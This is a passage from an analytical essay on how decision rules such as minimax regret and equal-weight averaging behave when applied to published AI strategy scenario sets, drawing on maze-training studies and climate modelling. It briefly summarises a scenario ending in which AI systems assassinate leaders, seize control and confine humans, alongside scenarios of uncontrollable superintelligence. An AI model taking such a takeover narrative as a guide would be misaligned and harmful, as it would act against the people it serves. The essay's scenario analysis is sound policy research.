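Regret-based training generally worked with lower shares of decisive mazes. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of the mazes were decisive, and some succeeded with fewer. But they failed when decisive mazes were so rare that the program seldom or never found one to store. One method also edits stored mazes, but in the main experiments its edits could not turn an ordinary maze into a decisive one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could do this, the method could prevent the failure even when the original training set had no decisive mazes.

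Poor regret estimates caused another failure. In the task with keys and chests, the editing method did worse than average-based training when it treated the highest reward achieved so far in a maze as the best possible. High rewards were hard to reach by chance in the decisive mazes, so the regret estimates there were unreliable. The same method did well when it used the exact best reward. Errors in a scenario table tend to inflate the largest regret, but a planner who doesn't know the best available option can also underestimate it.

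Ordinary mazes resemble copied scenarios, because adding more of them gives the program no new evidence about which goal is right. Adding them still reduces the weight of the decisive mazes in an average, but it doesn't affect a maximum. Similarly, in an average, 99 scenarios in which Hedge and Prepare do equally well could obscure one in which hedging fails.

The comparison has limits. A training program can search through millions of mazes, but an analyst usually works from a short, fixed list, and minimax regret can't account for a scenario that isn't on it. The program can also learn a policy that is best in every maze, while no AI strategy in the table is best in every scenario. So the government, unlike the mouse, has to do worse in one future to protect against another. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also deliberately tested the programs on decisive mazes, whereas an AI scenario that is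 rare on a list may simply be unlikely.

### Scenarios close to those on the list

Minimax regret gives some protection against unlisted scenarios if they are close to listed ones. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, trained programs to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, and treated each set of partners as a scenario. If every new partner's behaviour is within $\varepsilon$ of that of some training partner, the largest regret of the minimax regret policy rises by less than

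$$\varepsilon T^2 \rho,$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds and $\rho$ is the largest possible reward in a round. There is no comparable guarantee for the average, because all the new partners might resemble the worst one in training.

The bound can be very loose. Villin and colleagues tested it in a three-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a partner but both do better if they cooperate. The maximum reward per round was 5 and the new partners were within 0.5 of the old ones, so the bound allows the largest regret to rise by up to 22.5 points, even though no player can score more than 15 in the whole game. The largest regret rose only from 3.79 to 4.35. For a policy trained on equally weighted partners, it rose from 4.97 to 5.63.

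The factor $T^2$ is a reason for caution about long-range scenarios, because small differences in how people behave each year can add up. Two AI futures that look alike in 2027 may have very different payoffs by 2035.

Villin and colleagues also used a two-player cooking game, in which they had to estimate the best possible score for each set of partners. With unseen partners, minimax regret again had a lower maximum regret than equal weighting, at 248 against 327. But on a separate set of benchmark partners, a policy trained by maximin had a maximum regret of 118, compared with 187 for the one trained by minimax regret. When regrets are hard to estimate, training a policy to minimize its maximum regret doesn't always produce the policy with the lowest maximum regret.

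### Deciding which futures are possible

An analyst who finds a decisive scenario must still judge whether it belongs on the list, and Dominitz and Manski observe that the chosen action can depend on that judgment. In the AI table, leaving out Fast makes equal-weight averaging, maximin and minimax regret all switch from Hedge to Wait. Without Fast, Prepare also appears to be dominated, because Hedge does better in both Gradual and Plateau, so an analyst might discard Prepare before applying any rule.

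Dominitz and Manski describe what goes wrong when a list of possible futures is too short or too long. If it is too short, some options look dominated when they aren't. If it includes futures that the evidence rules out, some dominated options look undominated. Either error also distorts expected payoffs, worst payoffs and largest regrets.

Their own work on missing data suggests a way to build the list from evidence. Suppose 60% of the firms in a survey say whether AI has raised their output, and half of those say yes. The true share is 30% if all the firms that didn't answer would have said no, and 70% if they would all have said yes. Every share between those limits is a possible state. Adding an assumption narrows the range. If the share among the firms that didn't answer is within 10 percentage points of the share among those that did, the overall share is between 46% and 54%.

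Dominitz and Manski recommend starting with weak assumptions and strengthening them step by step, or starting with strong ones and weakening them, to see what each assumption adds. An analyst could do this with the split of Fast by replacing the two versions with a range for Hedge's payoff. If the evidence supports only a range from 20 to 100, minimax regret picks Prepare. If a further assumption raises the lower limit above 30, minimax regret picks Hedge, however many points in the range the analyst lists as separate scenarios.

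## How exposed are published AI strategy analyses?

Published AI strategy analyses appear not to compute minimax regret or an equal-weight average. They list scenarios, describe in words how a policy would fare in each, and recommend policies that seem to hold up across the list. Because they have no table of payoffs, copying a scenario can't shift an average, and merging scenarios can't lower the largest regret. But similar problems arise less formally, because someone chooses which scenarios to list and people still count the ones in which a policy helps.

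### How the scenario sets came about

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, gives the clearest account of how scenarios were selected. It was published in 2026 by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Cass-Beggs and da Mota prepared their scenarios for a workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, where about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed them. They chose five scenarios for 2030 from the 30 possible combinations of five rates of progress, two levels of human control over AI and three patterns of competition between developers.

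They favoured extreme futures, which they thought were harder to handle and more neglected. They treated a plateau and continued fast progress as nearly interchangeable, because nobody in a plateau could be confident it would last. They skipped human-level AI because they expect superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human abilities) to follow almost immediately. Although they consider human control of superintelligence highly unlikely on short timelines, they included it because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it.

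AI stalls in one of the five resulting scenarios and stops short of human level in another. The other three share the same main driver, superintelligence, and differ in whether there are several controllable systems, a single controllable one, or one or more that nobody can control. Cass-Beggs and da Mota assign no probabilities to the scenarios, though they call a stall unlikely.

The Centre for Future Generations began its set of scenarios with expert consultation and morphological analysis, which lists the values that several factors could take and looks for combinations that fit together (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025, *Advanced AI*). The five scenarios are Plateau, Big AI (a few firms dominate), Arms Race (between the United States and China), Diplomacy (governments cooperate after an incident or a credible warning) and Take-off (AI automates its own improvement). The Centre says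 in *The future of AI* that it chose them for their diversity as well as their plausibility. Choosing scenarios for variety is a sensible way to provoke discussion, but it gives a poor basis for equal weights, because unusual futures are included for being unlike the others.

RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* has eight scenarios. Geopolitic.ro (2025) describes three of them. Decentralised development strengthens America's rivals in "Cold War 2", centralised development strengthens the United States in "The New '90s", and the world halts development after a large AI malfunction in "The Corked Bottle". The technology publisher O'Reilly uses only two scenarios, in which AI is either an "economic singularity" or a normal technology, and looks for strategies that would survive both.

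If a reader gave equal weight to every scenario in a set, the weight on the fastest kind of progress would depend heavily on who published the set.

| Scenario set | Scenarios | With the fastest progress | Equal weight on them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| UK Government Office for Science | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Centre for Future Generations | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Hobbs and colleagues, for the OECD | 4 | 1 | 25% |
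| O'Reilly | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | 5 | 3 | 60% |

The sets define fast progress differently, so the five figures don't estimate the same probability. Disagreement about AI doesn't explain the range either. Cass-Beggs and da Mota reach 60% because they wanted to distinguish three dangers of superintelligence, not because they thought superintelligence was three times as likely as a stall.

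### Counting the scenarios in which a policy helps

Even without payoffs, a reader can average informally by counting the scenarios that favour each response. In their summary table, Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest international cooperation as the response in all three superintelligence scenarios. They suggest stronger cyber defences and wider adoption for the stall, and coordinated regulation for the scenario in between. A reader could fairly report that international cooperation is the main response in three of the five scenarios.

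That fraction depends on the level at which one counts. Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide the scenario with several controllable systems into two versions, according to whether companies or states control them, and the scenario with one controllable system into six, according to who controls it. The recount below is an illustration, not their calculation.

| What counts as one future | Futures | With superintelligence | Share |
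|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each of the original combinations | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| Each level of capability in the final set | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Each numbered scenario, with 3a and 3b as one | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Each scenario in the summary table | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Each version and sub-version | 11 | 9 | 82% |

All five rows come from the same publication, and a careful reader could defend any of them. However, Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of human-level AI or superintelligence within five years would justify preparation, given the stakes. Their argument rests on a probability and a judgement of severity rather than on such a count, and dividing superintelligence into more versions does not affect it as long as the 5% covers them all.

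The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* comes closer to a formal comparison. Seven staff members independently judged more than forty policies for Europe on urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance in the five scenarios, and each voted for a top ten. The centre kept twenty policies that it considers strong in all five scenarios. It describes the method as expert judgement and does not weight the scenarios.

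The centre says in which scenarios each policy matters most. One policy is a "CERN for AI", a jointly governed research institution modelled on the European physics laboratory. The centre calls it critical in Arms Race and Diplomacy, highly valuable in Take-off, important in Big AI and still valuable in Plateau.

These lines make it easy to recount the set under a second grouping. The count below is again an illustration, not the centre's own method. A policy counts as a top priority in a scenario if the centre calls it critical, essential, vital, most valuable or most urgent there. One column weights the five scenarios equally. The other gives a third of the weight to Plateau, a third to Take-off, and a ninth each to Big AI, Arms Race and Diplomacy, because the centre describes its set as running from Plateau to Take-off with three scenarios in between.

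| Policy | Top priority in | Equal weight per scenario | Equal weight per pace |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Collaborative AI tools and public AI skills | Plateau, Big AI, Take-off | 60% | 78% |
| Special zones for data centres | Big AI, Arms Race, Take-off | 60% | 56% |
| Foundational AI safety science | Arms Race, Take-off | 40% | 44% |
| CERN for AI | Arms Race, Diplomacy | 40% | 22% |
| Protecting national tax bases | Take-off | 20% | 33% |

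Protecting tax bases scores half as much as a CERN for AI if each scenario has equal weight, but one and a half times as much if each pace has equal weight. Switching to the second weighting, without changing any of the centre's judgements, also moves it above five other policies, including infrastructure for verifying international agreements and partnerships with countries such as Japan and Canada.

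The ranking also depends on which words are counted. If only "critical", "essential" and "vital" count, the collaborative tools qualify only in Take-off and drop from first place to a tie with tax bases. The reversal between tax bases and the CERN for AI still occurs under this stricter rule.

A policy's weakest rating doesn't depend on how the scenarios are grouped, provided each scenario keeps its own rating. Both tax bases and the CERN for AI matter least in Plateau, whether Plateau has a fifth of the weight or a third. Regrouping therefore can't change an analyst's report of where each policy is weakest.

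### From ratings to regrets

The centre's ratings are not enough to calculate regret, which requires comparing policies within one scenario. Each line only compares scenarios for a single policy. Both the data-centre zones and the CERN for AI are rated critical in Arms Race, but the ratings don't show which would help more, or by how much.

The twenty policies are also not rival options, since the centre presents them as a system and warns against adopting only some of them. A decision table would need mutually exclusive rows, such as three different packages with the same total cost. The seven evaluators could then score each package in each scenario from 0 to 100. Because they already judge independently, their disagreements would also show how large the scoring errors are.

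The analyst would also have to choose the columns, and the five scenarios may be too coarse. The Centre for Future Generations gives each scenario two endings, which differ considerably. In one ending of Plateau, a huge training run disappoints and AI ends up as a set of modest, useful products. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival openly releases a similar system, and hackers remove its safeguards. Limits on open release would do much more good in the second ending than in the first.

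The two endings of Take-off are even further apart. One leads to abundance and a pause for reflection. In the other, AI systems assassinate leaders, take control, and eventually confine the remaining humans to protected zones. The centre's summary of Take-off in *AI Preparedness* mentions great material gains and the difficulty of maintaining oversight, but not the confinement. A single rating for Take-off has to cover both endings, much as the half-and-half merge of Fast and Plateau averaged two futures that called for opposite policies. Most of the regret from leaving out a policy meant to prevent loss of control would probably come from the takeover ending.

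### Scenarios that depend on the choice

A decision table assumes that the option chosen doesn't affect which scenario occurs. Several published scenarios break this assumption because they describe what governments do. Diplomacy includes negotiated safety standards, and RAND's "Corked Bottle" includes a halt to development. Policies can make such outcomes more or less likely.

Suppose Europe is deciding whether to build tools for verifying an AI treaty. The expense of building them lowers its payoff from 80 to 70 in the Diplomacy scenario and from 30 to 20 in Arms Race. Not building is better in both scenarios, so an analyst would discard the option to build before applying any decision rule. But if building the tools raises the chance of Diplomacy from 20% to 60%, the expected payoff rises from 40 to 50.

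The remedy is to define the columns by facts that Europe's choice can't change. One column then covers worlds in which the United States and China would sign an agreement only if they could verify it, and the other covers worlds in which they wouldn't sign at all.

| Option | Would sign if verifiable | Would never sign | Largest regret | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Build the tools | 70 | 20 | 10 | 45 |
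| Don't build them | 30 | 30 | 40 | 30 |

Minimax regret and equal-weight averaging now both favour building. The mistake in the original table did not involve copies, and checking for partition invariance would not have revealed it.

### One unlikely scenario

Cass-Beggs and da Mota's choice to include controllable superintelligence shows how much depends on what an analyst lists. Imagine a government that can either race to build superintelligence or help to prevent it. In this invented table, success with a controllable system scores 100, loss of control scores 0, and doing without superintelligence scores 40. (This ignores the risks of war and tyranny that Cass-Beggs and da Mota see even when humans keep control.)

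| Option | Controllable | Uncontrollable | Largest regret | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Race | 100 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| Prevent | 40 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

Minimax regret and equal-weight averaging both favour racing. If the analyst omits the controllable column as too unlikely, both favour prevention. Splitting that column into one for several controllable systems and one for a single controllable system, as Cass-Beggs and da Mota do, raises the average for racing to about 67 but does not change the largest regrets.

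When scenarios are weighted by probability, racing is better only if the chance of control is above 40%. Cass-Beggs and da Mota put it far lower on short timelines, although they give no figure. They list the controllable scenarios because people working towards such a future should think about its dangers, which is a good reason for a workshop. But minimax regret gives these scenarios the same influence on a decision as every other scenario, even without copies, and they may not deserve it.

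### Proposals for more formal methods

Some researchers want AI governance to adopt methods from water and climate planning. One such method is Robust Decision Making, in which analysts simulate thousands of futures, test policies in all of them, look for the conditions in which each policy fails, and revise it. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends this approach over current practice. It argues that Responsible Scaling Policies, the rules by which AI companies decide when a model is safe enough to deploy, can restrain a single company but adapt poorly to shocks across the industry. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduces AI governance researchers to simulation models built for this kind of analysis. Both argue for using the method, but published results from applying it to actual AI policies still seem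 to be missing.

Simulating thousands of futures would not by itself remove the problem of equal weights. Analysts who use Robust Decision Making often report the share of simulated futures in which a policy meets its target. That share is an equal-weight average of successes and failures, so it depends on which quantity the analyst samples evenly. In the earlier example of a milestone 10 to 20 years away, a policy that needs more than 15 years succeeds in half of the runs if the analyst samples years evenly, but in a third if the analyst samples the pace of progress evenly. The policy's largest regret is the same either way, as long as both samples cover the range closely enough.

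Other recent work uses formal models without either rule, or seeks robustness without calculation. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race between nations as a series of games with stated payoffs. The uncertainty is about what rivals will choose, and Root predicts their most likely actions from their incentives instead of listing the possible actions as scenarios of equal standing. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prioritize measures that avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and keep its later options open. This is closer to maximin than to counting scenarios, because it aims to limit the worst outcome.

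The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes a simpler test: anyone recommending a policy should be able to write one plausible, detailed scenario in which the policy makes things better. A policy needs only one such scenario to pass, so adding copies of a scenario can't affect the result. The project treats this as a minimum standard and asks for policies that would also work in many other worlds. It also warns that writing a scenario in detail can make it seem more likely than it is.

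Writing scenarios can still improve a plan. While writing one in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, the project's researchers realised that much of the technology needed to verify the pause didn't exist. They added an earlier programme to develop it and changed their policy priorities as a result. They would not have found this gap by weighting a finished list of scenarios.

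### What climate researchers can calculate

Climate economists have computed minimax regret for more than a decade. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that link the climate and the economy, describes two examples. Iverson (2012) applied the rule to emissions policy under uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, how much damage warming does, and how much weight to put on the environment relative to growth. Cai, Golub and Hertel (2017) used it to choose investments in agricultural research under several standard projections of how societies will develop.

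Like Rennels and colleagues, they could do this because a climate-economy model gives a welfare figure for any policy in any scenario. AI strategists have no widely accepted model of this kind, which probably explains the missing regret tables better than any objection to the rule does. They could use expert scores instead, but those are subject to the scoring errors that make heavily split futures look worse.

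Large archives of climate emissions scenarios can also become lopsided, because they pool runs from many modelling teams and a team that contributes more runs has more influence on a plain median. In an invented archive, one team submits five runs that all reach net-zero emissions in 2050, while two other teams submit one run each, reaching it in 2060 and 2070. The median run reaches net zero in 2050. If each team gets equal weight, the median moves to 2060. But weighting teams equally also has a drawback, since a team may submit five runs because it tested five different policies.

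AI scenario writers are also a fairly close group. The Centre for Future Generations thanks Cass-Beggs, da Mota, two members of the AI Futures Project and a researcher at RAND for advice on its scenarios. It also thanks Hobbs and Docherty, who went on to write the OECD's working paper. The centre notes that its advisers don't necessarily endorse the result. Sharing drafts helps catch mistakes, but if four of these groups publish a scenario in which AI automates its own research, their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent judgements would be. An analyst who averages over their scenarios could count the same line of thought several times.

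### Checks for an analyst

*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* describes the most common response to deep uncertainty as trying different models, scenarios or parameter values and seeing whether the conclusions hold. An analyst can test the list of scenarios in the same way, by trying different lists. For the AI table, this takes a few minutes with a spreadsheet.

The analyst should **duplicate each scenario** in turn and record how many times it must be listed to change the equal-weight choice. In the AI table, listing Fast or Plateau three times is enough. If somebody could reasonably have written up that future as three scenarios, the average is too fragile to support a recommendation without evidence for the weights. Duplication should not change the largest regrets, and if it does, the spreadsheet contains an error. If a report has no numbers, the analyst can group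 its claims differently and count them again, as with the CERN for AI.

**Merging two scenarios.** Averaging the Fast and Gradual payoffs gives 65 for Prepare, 60 for Hedge and 32.5 for Wait. Hedge still ranks first under both rules, but Wait's largest regret drops from 70 to 32.5, below Prepare's, which is still 50. The analyst should restore the separate columns whenever a merger changes the order like this, even if the top option stays the same, because somebody may later rule out that option as too expensive.

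An analyst can vary the weights and report which ones give an option the highest average, instead of reporting a single average. Hedge does at least as well as Prepare if the weight on Fast is no more than 1/3 + (2/3 × the weight on Plateau). It does at least as well as Wait if the weight on Plateau is no more than 0.2 + (1.8 × the weight on Fast).

| Weight on Fast | Weights on Plateau for which Hedge is best or tied |
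|---:|---|
| 0% | up to 20% |
| 10% | up to 38% |
| 20% | up to 56% |
| 30% | any |
| 50% | 25% or more |
| Over 60% | none |

Readers with their own view of AI progress can find the relevant row and see whether the recommendation holds for them. Hedge is best for about half of all possible weightings, but replacing the table with that number would bring back the original problem, because it depends on treating every weighting as equally important and would change if someone split a column.

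An analysis should name the scenario in which each option has its largest regret. Prepare's occurs in Plateau and Wait's in Fast, while Hedge falls 20 points short in both. None occurs in Gradual, so the scores there could be badly wrong without changing the minimax regret choice, as long as no option beats Hedge in that scenario by 50 points or more. The analyst should therefore spend most of the available time on Fast and Plateau, checking whether they are possible, whether they contain versions with very different payoffs, and whether the government could really carry out the policies that do best in them.
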